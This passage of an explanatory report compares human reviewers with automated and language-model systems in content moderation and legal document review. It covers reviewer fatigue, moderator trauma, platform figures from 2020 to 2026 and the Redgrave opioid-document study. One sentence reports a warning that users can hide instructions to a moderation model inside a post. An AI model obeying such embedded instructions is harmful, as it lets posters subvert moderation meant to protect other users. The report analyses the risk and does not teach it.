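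If the platform sends people only the uncertain cases, each decision takes more effort. People in Davidson's hate-speech experiment took 31% longer over the harder comparisons. If every post in a queue took that much longer, a reviewer's pace would fall from 320 posts an hour to about 244. A platform that kept the old quota would be asking reviewers to rush the posts that need the most thought. Sending only uncertain cases also removes the easy posts between hard ones, but none of the experiments above tested whether that makes people tire sooner.

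The most awkward case is a reviewer who checks the decisions of a very accurate classifier. The rare targets are now the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 decisions and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct ones:

| | Classifier makes 500 errors | Classifier makes 10 errors | Classifier makes 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors the reviewer misses | 7% | 7% | 30% |
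| Errors corrected | 465 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Errors introduced | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Net improvement | 462.5 | 4.3 | 2 |

The miss rates come from Wolfe's work on visual search and may be quite different for moderation. With a classifier this accurate, the reviewer adds little even at the lower miss rate, and only half as much at the higher one. If the reviewer wrongly overturned 1% of correct decisions instead of 0.5%, their checks would make the results worse at either miss rate.

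### Disturbing material

Many moderators spend their days looking at violence and abuse. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors and studied 45 people in the US, including data labelers and technical-support workers for comparison. Across the two samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. In the US group, clinical interviewers rated moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of the other workers.

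Negative thoughts, continuing stress and avoidant ways of coping predicted worse symptoms, including three months later. Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace culture also tended to be more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that working conditions and individual responses matter as well as the amount of exposure. They recommend limits on daily exposure, more supportive teams and training in coping skills, but their study didn't test these measures. It also didn't assess the accuracy of decisions, so it can't show whether distressed moderators make more mistakes.

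Making the material less unpleasant to read may protect reviewers. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that hides the name of the group a comment attacks, replaces insults with milder wording, and can let the moderator click to see the original. They divided 80 people, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, into four equal groups. Each person judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hate speech.

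| | Original text | Target hidden | Insults softened | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Fatigue score, before → after | 2.6 → 9.1 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 3.8 → 10.5 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The changes made the comments seem less hateful, but they didn't clearly reduce fatigue or bad mood. Mood worsened by similar amounts in all four groups. Since nobody judged only harmless comments, we can't tell how much of the decline came from hate speech and how much from making 100 decisions in a row. Participants were more positive about the changes than the scores suggest, and 75% of those who saw only softened insults said the softening protected their well-being. A single short session might not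 reveal benefits that build up over months.

Park and colleagues describe recall as slightly higher with softened text, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The full tool's 9-point gain is about one standard error (calculated here), so chance could easily explain it. The experiment was also too small to show that altering the text is harmless. For the group that couldn't see the target, the results are consistent with anything from a 12-point loss of accuracy to a 4-point gain.

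Moderators took 25 or 26 minutes instead of 18 when the insults were softened, so they got through about 30% fewer comments an hour. Under a policy that removes only the worst abuse, the lower severity ratings could also lead moderators to leave up comments that should be removed, unless they check the original wording.

The evidence is more encouraging for images. Park and colleagues cite one experiment in which blurred and grey images improved moderators' mood without reducing their accuracy, and another in which letting moderators reveal parts of a blurred image as needed lowered distress further. Blurring video and removing its color also left accuracy about the same, and people felt that a cartoon effect reduced negative emotions. A moderator can often recognize a violent scene from a blurred picture, but judging a hateful comment requires understanding the meaning that makes it upsetting.

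### Breaks, rotation and planted items

The evidence on breaks that Park and colleagues review is about mood rather than tiredness. In one study, pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. In another, cute and relaxing pictures didn't help people moderating racist, sexist and threatening text. Breaks also seem unlikely to stop a category from widening, since Levari's students could rest after every 50 dots and their idea of blue still widened.

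Rotating moderators between queues would limit how long anyone spends on the most disturbing material. None of these studies tested rotation on moderators, but the skin-lesion experiment suggests a possible drawback. People who had received feedback while working through a set with little disease remained more reluctant to report disease in the next set. A moderator who moves from a queue with few violations to one with many might also miss some at first, so a few practice items at the changeover could help.

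According to Becker and colleagues, several other methods failed to reduce the number of rare targets people missed in visual search. These included forcing people to wait before they answered, showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, and splitting the image into two stages. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Planted targets worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, once with 50 extra displays that came with feedback and once without them. In one version, the extra displays were spread throughout the task and all contained a T. In the other, they were grouped in the middle and half contained a T. Both versions helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict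 low prevalence visual search performance* reports that grouped targets also increased false alarms in an earlier test, so a platform would need to watch for both misses and false alarms.

The later experiments suggest that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that they help people find only targets that resemble the planted ones. Planted examples of known scams, for instance, might do little to help reviewers catch a new kind of scam. For reviewers who check a classifier's decisions, the planted items would need to be realistic classifier mistakes.

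The number of planted items is also a problem when violations are very rare. To raise the share of violations in *N* items from *p* to *t*, a platform has to plant

*N* × (*t* − *p*) / (1 − *t*)

violations. Becker and colleagues' 50 scattered targets raised the share from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% from 1% would take 320 planted violations for every 1,000 real posts, so reviewers would spend nearly a quarter of their decisions on them. If the violations are disturbing, the remedy also adds to the harm.

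Airports already plant targets using Threat Image Projection, a system many countries require. It inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately after a correct detection. Authorities use it mainly for training and monitoring, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Becker and colleagues think it may also improve detection directly, but their experiments with students don't establish that.

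Platforms that already use test items to measure reviewers' accuracy could place them at random times and compare the results by hour to see whether accuracy falls during a shift. Random timing would avoid the problem of different posts arriving at different times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% between two hours, a platform would need roughly 200 test items in each hour. That is too many for one reviewer, but a team of 20 would need ten each per hour.

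## What has happened when platforms gave moderation to machines?

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent their moderators home and relied more on software. Both companies published figures for the months before and after. This is the closest thing to an experiment in removing human review from a large platform, but the companies also changed how they used their software in the same months, and neither had a comparison group.

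### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's reviewers normally check videos that its software has flagged. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that, with far fewer reviewers, the company let the software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to flag fewer videos and leave more violations up. In the table, the removals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the numbers of appeals and reinstatements come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last row is this report's own calculation.

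| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Creators appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals they won rose from 25% to 50%. If the owners of wrongly removed videos were equally likely to appeal in both periods, the rate of wrongful removals roughly doubled and their number roughly quadrupled. The real increase may have been larger, because YouTube mostly stopped giving creators strikes, its formal penalties, for videos it removed without human review, so they had less reason to appeal. The comparison is also less certain because in June 2020 Google changed how it counted appeals, according to its *YouTube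 Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

We can't calculate from the appeals alone how often the software and the remaining reviewers were wrong. The error rate was about 1.4% if creators appealed every wrongful removal, and about 50% if the videos that nobody appealed were wrongly removed as often as the appealed ones.

YouTube reported that its reviewers cleared "millions" of videos each quarter that its software had flagged. If that means at least two million, then at least 26% of the software's flags were wrong, even if it had flagged all 5.6 million videos removed in early 2020. Without reviewers, many of the cleared videos would have been removed unless YouTube raised its threshold.

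YouTube accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, the most sensitive areas, rather than raise the threshold. Removals there more than tripled and included innocent videos of dares and challenges. The 2020 figures therefore describe software that YouTube had deliberately set to remove too much. A higher threshold would have produced fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. As reviewers returned, YouTube assigned them to the areas where it expected them to help most.

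### Facebook in 2020

The number of posts Facebook acted on rose in some categories and fell in others. The April–June figures come mainly from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), and the July–September ones from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| Posts acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
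| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | – |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | – |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | – | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | – | 481,000 | 1.0 million |

Rosen attributes the rise in hate speech removals to better detection software, which Facebook had extended to more languages. The company relied heavily on people to review content involving suicide and child exploitation, partly because their decisions help the software find identical or nearly identical copies. If no reviewer labels an image, the software may leave its copies up, so losing reviewers can reduce automated removals too. According to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), the material was too graphic for people to review at home, so the company brought a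 small number of reviewers back to its offices.

Instagram's figures for these two categories rose sharply in the next quarter, when more reviewers were working, and this supports Facebook's explanation. But the figures for suicide and self-injury on Facebook itself had begun to fall earlier. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) gives 5 million posts for the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million for the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 for the second. Reviewers went home only in March, so their absence can't explain most of the first, larger fall. Facebook also revised some of its 2020 counts in this category, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

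None of these counts measures accuracy. A platform that acts on more hate speech may be catching more of it, removing more harmless posts, or seeing more hate speech on its service. Appeals and prevalence estimates would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that quarter, and it couldn't calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence. With fewer reviewers, the company also knew less about how well its software was working.

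### What Meta and TikTok automate now

In 2020, moderation software was mostly classifiers trained for particular policies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since given part of the work to language models. In 2025 it began using them to clear harmless posts from review queues, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta's newer tools are also built on language models, and that its human moderators have included staff from contractors such as Accenture.

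In 2025, Meta gave language models roughly half of the moderation requests that people would otherwise have handled, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The company planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The *Financial Times* expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality.

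From July to September 2025, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos, and its automated systems found and removed 186.6 million of them, or 91%, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. That is a share of removals, while Meta's "half" is a share of review requests, so the two figures don't show which company relies more on people. TikTok's figure also excludes the useful work moderators do when they watch a suspicious video and allow it.

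TikTok also put 8.95 million videos back after further review, about 4.4% of those it had removed. That total doesn't separate mistakes made by people from those made by software. If software made all of them, TikTok reversed 4.8% of the software's removals and none of the other 17.9 million. If software made none, TikTok reversed half of those 17.9 million. The first case is probably much closer to the truth.

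Meta's closest equivalent is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which it began to publish in 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

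Meta measures precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. This method is better than counting successful appeals because it includes removals nobody challenged. But the sample mixes decisions by software and reviewers, and Meta publishes one figure for both. In the worked example from the first section, review raised the precision of the classifier's flags from 31% to about 90%. An outsider who saw only the 90% could not tell how much the reviewer had contributed.

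Precision also doesn't measure missed violations, and a platform can reduce its mistakes by removing less. In January 2025 Meta changed its policies to allow more speech. It then reported that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the US, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. In some categories, though, total removals had fallen by as much as 50%, according to eMarketer. If a company removes half as many posts and one in ten is still a mistake, it makes half as many mistakes without becoming more accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges the trade-off between missing violations and making too many mistakes.

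The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. They must also report the number, qualifications and language skills of their human moderators, but not the moderators' error rate, so a platform can comply without comparing the accuracy of human and automated moderation.

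### Meta's tests of language models against reviewers

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before putting the model in charge. The table lists the early results Meta announced in March 2026.

| Task | Result | What Meta compared or counted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations caught, over 60% fewer mistakes | The model against review teams |
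| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 more attempts stopped per day | Attempts that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities | User reports down by over 80% for those most often impersonated | Reports before and after |
| Scam ads and other serious violations | Views down by 7% | Views before and after |

The first result is the most useful because it covers both kinds of error. A platform that lowers its threshold for removal catches more violations but also makes more wrongful removals, so a change in threshold alone can't explain an improvement in both. The scam figure doesn't rule out that explanation because it leaves out how many honest messages the system blocked. In the other two tests, reports or views could have fallen for reasons besides the model, and neither result shows how human reviewers would have done on the same cases.

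Meta later said that, on average across its tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (company statement quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). This is a much smaller advantage than in the test on sexual solicitation. If Meta's reviewers were wrong about 10% of posts, for example, the systems would be wrong about 8.7%. The statement omits the error rates for both reviewers and systems, the number of posts tested, and separate results for each language and policy.

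Even a small advantage for the model matters if the alternative is a contracted reviewer working through a long queue of disturbing material. A platform has to choose between the model and the reviewers it actually employs, not an ideal moderator. If the two are equally accurate, the model is likely to be cheaper and faster, and it spares people from looking at the material.

The models can also connect pieces of information that a reviewer may not. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a reviewer, but the software flagged the combination as a takeover. Models can also check posts that no reviewer would have had time to see. Meta reports that its systems now work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Even a mediocre model might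 be an improvement in a language for which the company had no reviewers.

Independent comparisons are harder to find. Barnoy's study of OpenWeb, described earlier, compared the platform's AI system with professional moderators on real comments, but the two had slightly different choices to make. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, the software first decided whether to publish a comment or hold it, and the moderators then made the final decision to publish or block it. Holding a doubtful comment for review isn't a mistake, even if a moderator later publishes it. Barnoy doesn't conclude that either was more accurate, because his study had no correct answers to score them against.

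### Where the models may still do worse

Dupré reports that some Meta employees told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's AI systems had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and that affected users had more difficulty getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that its tests showed fewer mistakes and that users could appeal.

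These employees see failures that don't show up in a company average, but they can't easily tell how common the failures are. The users who reach them have usually had something go wrong, and staff whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. The outside evidence has a similar weakness. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the organisation Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Some of the increase may have come from growing awareness of the group, and Meta announced its wider use of the new systems only in March.

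Still, both accounts could be true. Suppose that Meta's reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts of every kind, and that a model does better on the four-fifths of posts that need little context:

| | Share of posts | Reviewers wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that need little context | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Posts that depend on context or a less common language | 20% | 10% | 15.5% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

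The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers overall, which matches Meta's claim, but 55% more on a fifth of the posts. Replacing every reviewer with the model would reduce errors, but sending that fifth to people and leaving the rest to the model would reduce them further, to 7.6% of posts. These figures are invented, and reviewers may get more than 10% of difficult posts wrong, which would weaken the case for keeping them.

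Posts that repeat offensive or violent words for a legitimate purpose are a likely source of such errors. They include satire, news reports and counter-speech, which quotes abuse to oppose it. In May 2023, for example, a Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a politician who had called in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One human reviewer found a violation and another didn't. Policy specialists then decided that the video could stay up, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of its hardest decisions, agreed in 2024.

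Ordinary human review didn't settle that case either, because the two reviewers disagreed. A specialist who could consider the political situation and the purpose of the report did help. Difficult posts like this one justify keeping specialists, and a reliable way to reach them, more than they justify keeping a large contracted workforce. Meta's plan keeps specialists, but its employees complain, among other things, that difficult cases no longer reach anyone who can help. The systems in the Pakistani case were older than the ones Meta is now introducing, so the example can't show how often a current language model would make the same mistake.

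The two sides disagree most directly about new slang. With a language model, a platform can add a new code word for a drug to the written policy and apply the change everywhere at once, without retraining the model. Meta expects its systems to adapt quickly to code words and emoji meanings, and assigns AI to areas where sellers and scammers keep changing their tactics. Human reviewers would have to learn each new term, and some would learn it later than others.

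Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models learn from past language, while the meaning of words keeps changing and differs between communities. Moderators who belong to a community learn about these changes as they work, and if they stop, the community loses that knowledge. Neumann and colleagues also warn that users can hide instructions to the model inside a post, and that a written prompt doesn't fully control what a model does. They present arguments rather than measurements, so the paper can't show how often these problems cause wrong decisions.

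Both arguments may be right about different steps. A model can apply a rule about a new term to millions of posts faster than a workforce can, but someone or something has to notice the term first. Users' reports, random audits and models that look for unusual patterns can help with that. Meta's published results don't show how long its systems take to recognise a new term without human help.

Automation also makes some mistakes more abrupt. At the end of 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of harmless posts that Meta wrongly acted on, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A faulty update can affect every post at once, whereas a reviewer who misreads a rule affects only one queue. The faulty update is also easier to correct everywhere once found, provided the company still has people who check the system's decisions.

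### Why company figures leave the question open

Most of Meta's evidence depends on labels made by people it employs, and a change in how they label can look like a change in the content on the platform. In its report for late 2025, Meta estimated that nudity and sexual activity had risen from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Instagram to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing such content on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. That reduction is about as large as the earlier change Meta attributed to reviewer training and procedures.

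Meta had also announced in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Part of the reduction could come from the change in method. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, the estimate will omit violations that both miss.

The reference labels matter in direct comparisons too. If a company develops a model using its most experienced reviewers' decisions, then scores the model and its contracted reviewers against similar decisions, the comparison favors the model because it was developed to match that standard. The company may accept this because it wants its policy applied consistently, but a higher score doesn't show that the model would do better by the standards of an independent specialist in the relevant language and culture.

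Averages can also hide serious problems in small groups. If precision fell from 90% to 50% in a language that accounts for 0.5% of Meta's removals, half of the removals in that language would be mistakes, but Meta's worldwide precision would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Meta samples posts in multiple languages but reports a single global figure for each platform.

Outsiders can't correct for any of this because the companies have no shared test set. They write different policies, see different posts and count different things. A fair comparison would give the same random sample of posts, including some that stayed up, separately to the model and to reviewers working at their usual pace. Specialists from outside the company would supply the reference labels without seeing either set of answers, and the company would publish both false positives and false negatives for each language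 and policy.

Confirming a small average difference in this way takes many posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8.7%, a test would need roughly 7,900 posts for each side if the two sides judged separate samples, and somewhat fewer if both judged the same posts. Detecting the larger gap in the table above, between 10% and 15.5%, would take only about 570 posts for each side. A platform could therefore run a fairly small test in each language and policy to find where a model is much worse than its reviewers, and keep people there while it automates the rest.

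## What do comparisons in document review show?

People and software are easier to compare in document review than on social media. The collection is fixed, so both can label the same documents, and an expert who hasn't seen either set of labels can score those documents too. The law firm Redgrave published such a comparison, a case study of opioid-industry documents, in June 2026. It shared its data with outside researchers, who drew a different conclusion.

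### From keyword searches to active learning

David Blair and M. E. Maron published the best-known early test in 1985. Lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit searched about 40,000 documents with IBM's full-text search software. They kept refining their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found only about 20%. The missed documents often described the same events in words the lawyers hadn't thought to search for. Because the lawyers read only what their searches returned, they couldn't tell what was missing.

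In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), Grossman and Cormack compared technology-assisted review with manual review, using mock lawsuits from TREC's 2009 evaluation. Across five requests, the technology-assisted entries averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the law students and contract lawyers who reviewed by hand. The people who used the technology read only about 2% of the collection.

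The difference in recall was not statistically clear, so most of the advantage was in precision. Low prevalence helps explain the manual reviewers' 32% precision, because responsive documents made up 0.3% to 1.5% of the 569,034 emails, according to Cormack and Grossman. At the median of 0.6%, a reviewer who finds 59% of the responsive emails and wrongly accepts 0.8% of the rest has a precision of about 31%. Grossman and Cormack also picked the most successful entries, four of them from a team at Cormack's own university. The results therefore show what skilled teams could achieve with the technology, which may be more than a typical law firm would achieve. In 2012, a federal judge relied on research of this kind when he became the first to approve TAR, according to an article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

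The most common form of TAR is now continuous active learning (CAL), the cycle described in the first section, in which reviewers keep reading the top-scoring documents. One open-source version works roughly like this:

1. A lawyer supplies a responsive document, or writes a description that the software treats as one.
2. The software picks 100 documents at random and provisionally treats them as not responsive. When responsive documents are rare, nearly all of these guesses are right.
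3. It trains a classifier on the guesses and on any labels from reviewers, then scores every unread document.
4. Reviewers read the top-scoring documents and label them. The first batch is a single document, and each later batch is about 10% larger than the one before.
5. The software drops its guesses, keeps the reviewers' labels and returns to step 2.
6. The lawyers stop when new batches contain very few responsive documents.

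When a reviewer accepts an email about sales bonuses, emails with similar wording rise in the ranking. But when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, similar ones fall, and reviewers may never read them.

### The Redgrave study

The 45,004 documents came from a public archive and had belonged to the drug maker Mallinckrodt. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them. A document that merely mentioned opioids or sales didn't qualify.

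The study compared two ways of finding these documents. In one, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR for Review, a generative AI tool made by the software company Relativity, and the tool labelled every document. In the other, reviewers worked through documents in the order set by Relativity's older active-learning tool. The reviewers came from Cimplifi, a company that runs document reviews, and didn't know they were part of a study, according to the company's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). They therefore had no special reason to be more careful than usual.

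An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and found 73 responsive. The hours in the table come from *Results Are In*, an account by Keeling, one of Redgrave's managing partners. The document counts are calculated here from the published percentages.

| In the expert's sample | aiR | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
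| Other documents selected | 160 | 73 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Working time for the whole collection | 18 hours, one lawyer | 1,123 hours, 24 people |

The gap in recall is too large to attribute to chance. But aiR also selected more than twice as many documents that the expert rejected as the reviewers did. If missed and unneeded documents count equally as errors, aiR made 169 errors in the sample and the reviewers made 99. aiR found 17 more responsive documents than the reviewers but selected 87 more unneeded ones, or about five for each extra responsive document. A party that considers a missed document more than five times as bad as an unneeded one would therefore prefer aiR's result.

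### One process had a human filter

Cormack and Grossman argue that the headline figures compare different tasks. They reanalysed the data and pointed out that the contract lawyers could reject any document that the active-learning tool selected, while nobody could reject aiR's selections. They calculated each tool's recall with and without the contract lawyers as a filter:

| Recall | Without a human filter | With a human filter |
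|---|---|---|
| Active-learning tool | 97.2% | 64% |
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |

The headlines compared aiR's 88% without the contract lawyers' filtering to the older tool's 64% with it. When the lawyers filter both tools' results, the older tool is ahead by only three or four documents in the sample.

The contract lawyers' review limits recall no matter which tool comes before it. The lawyers rejected 25 of the 73 documents that the expert accepted, or 34%. Even if a tool found all 73, only 48 would remain after their review, a recall of 66%. The active-learning tool gave the lawyers 71 of the 73, and they kept 47, so a better tool could have added at most one document.

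The active-learning tool had selected 34,409 documents, about 76% of the collection. In the sample, the lawyers removed about 620 unneeded documents from that selection, but also 24 responsive ones (calculated here). By the expert's standard, this filtering was worthwhile unless missing one responsive document does more harm than handing over about 26 unneeded ones.

For the same reason, the 97.2% doesn't show that the older tool sorts documents better. It selected more than three times as many documents as aiR did. Cormack and Grossman accept that using active learning in this way, without a human filter, would probably take too much review time to be proportionate. They propose another method, Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL), for cases where the software makes the final decision. As S-CAL works down its ranking, reviewers label only a sample of the documents, and each label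 also stands for some of the documents they didn't read. The labels are used to train the classifier and to estimate how many responsive documents each part of the ranking contains.

S-CAL needed only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels to roughly match aiR. Reading that many documents at the review team's pace would take about 50 to 65 hours (calculated here), more than the 18 hours for aiR but far less than 1,123. S-CAL also lets lawyers stop at any point in the ranking, while aiR offered only two usable cutoffs. The strict cutoff kept documents that aiR rated "responsive" or "highly responsive". The liberal cutoff, which produced the 88%, also kept documents that aiR rated "marginal" or that returned an error.

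The overlap with the expert's labels was 0.42 for aiR at its strict cutoff, 0.36 for S-CAL, 0.32 for the contract lawyers and 0.28 for aiR at its liberal cutoff. S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the contract lawyers who had trained it did. This can happen if some of the lawyers' errors were random slips, which a classifier can't learn as a pattern. But with only 73 responsive documents, each overlap has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could explain both this difference and the one between S-CAL and aiR at its strict cutoff.

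Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. That figure holds only if nobody reads the documents aiR selects, about 10,000 in the full collection. Reading them at the contract lawyers' pace would take roughly 250 to 330 hours and reduce the saving to between 69% and 76% (calculated here). If the lawyers could also reject documents as they read, recall would fall from 88% to 59.5%.

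Almost everyone involved has something to gain from the results. Relativity sells aiR, although it also sells the older tool. Redgrave advises clients on document review and uses generative tools in that work. Cimplifi calls itself neutral but sells reviews that combine people and AI. Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and S-CAL, the methods that did best in their reanalysis. Redgrave shared the data, so critics could test its conclusions, but it has kept aiR's instructions confidential. Relativity wouldn't tell Cormack and Grossman what aiR would cost beyond the allowance in a subscription.

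The study also covered a single case, with one team of reviewers and one set of instructions. Cormack and Grossman note that the opioid lawsuits received heavy press coverage. A language model may therefore have learned about them in training, which would give it an advantage it would lack in an obscure dispute.

### A check that reported complete recall

Before the expert's review, the team using active learning had run an elusion test, which samples the documents the software set aside and checks how many are responsive. The sample contained no responsive documents, so the tool reported 100% recall. Recall estimated from the expert's sample was 64%.

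ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by an association of e-discovery specialists, explains how both figures could come from the same review. Let *R* be the number of documents that reviewers marked responsive, *U* the number nobody read and *e* the share of responsive documents in a sample of the unread ones. The elusion test calculates

estimated recall = *R* / (*R* + *e* × *U*).

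The formula treats every document the reviewers accepted as truly responsive and every one they rejected as truly not. If *e* is zero, estimated recall is 100% even if the reviewers wrongly rejected half the responsive documents they read. ACEDS gives an invented example with 5 million documents:

| | Marked responsive | Marked not responsive | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
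| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column of samples and gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers read and rejected most of the missing documents.

The gap can be almost as wide in real reviews. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues on 169,000 documents from a real case. In five results, the elusion method overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst, its estimate was 91%, compared with 55% from the fuller samples. Courts handling groups of lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices have both rejected plans to rely on an elusion test alone. The ACEDS article's author has advised plaintiffs in both, and plaintiffs benefit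 from stricter checks, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

An elusion rate can also mislead people who read it as the opposite of recall. In the Redgrave study, it was 1% for aiR and 3% for the reviewers, which sounds like a small difference. If *u* is the share of the collection that a process leaves out and *p* is the prevalence,

recall = 1 − *e* × *u* / *p*,

where *e* is now the share of responsive documents among everything left out. For the reviewers, that is 1 − 0.03 × 0.88 / 0.073, or 64%. If 30% of the collection had been responsive and they had left out 70% of it, the same 3% would have meant a recall of 93%. Another article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy recommends a single random sample from the whole collection, labelled by people who don't know how the review classified each document. This measures what the people and the software missed together.

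### The expert who changed his mind

After his blind review, Redgrave's expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive, this time with access to aiR's explanations and the passages it cited. He changed ten labels to responsive, about one in 15. Keeling presents this as evidence that the tool can help experts catch what they missed.

Legal technology analyst Cameron adds in the critique *Gen AI TAR* that the expert moved another six documents to "borderline". If the ten changes were right, the expert's first review had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. He may have missed others that aiR also rejected, but nobody asked him to review those again.

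The ten changes would raise aiR's recall only slightly, from 88% (64 of 73) to 89% (74 of 83). Its precision would rise from 29% to 33%. Its recall would still be higher than the reviewers', which would fall to 57% if they had rejected all ten documents and rise to 69% if they had accepted them (all figures calculated here).

But Cameron points out that no second expert checked whether the changes were right. The expert may have noticed something he had overlooked, or aiR's arguments may have led him to a weaker reading, as happened to some of the fact-checkers described earlier. Also, nobody showed him arguments against the documents he had accepted, so the test could only add responsive documents.

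Cameron proposes a test in both directions, in which an independent expert judges whether each change was an improvement. Ideally, that expert would not know which label came first. Nobody has run this test yet, so the ten reversals show only that a second look can change an expert's decisions, not how often it corrects them.

### A closer look at borderline documents

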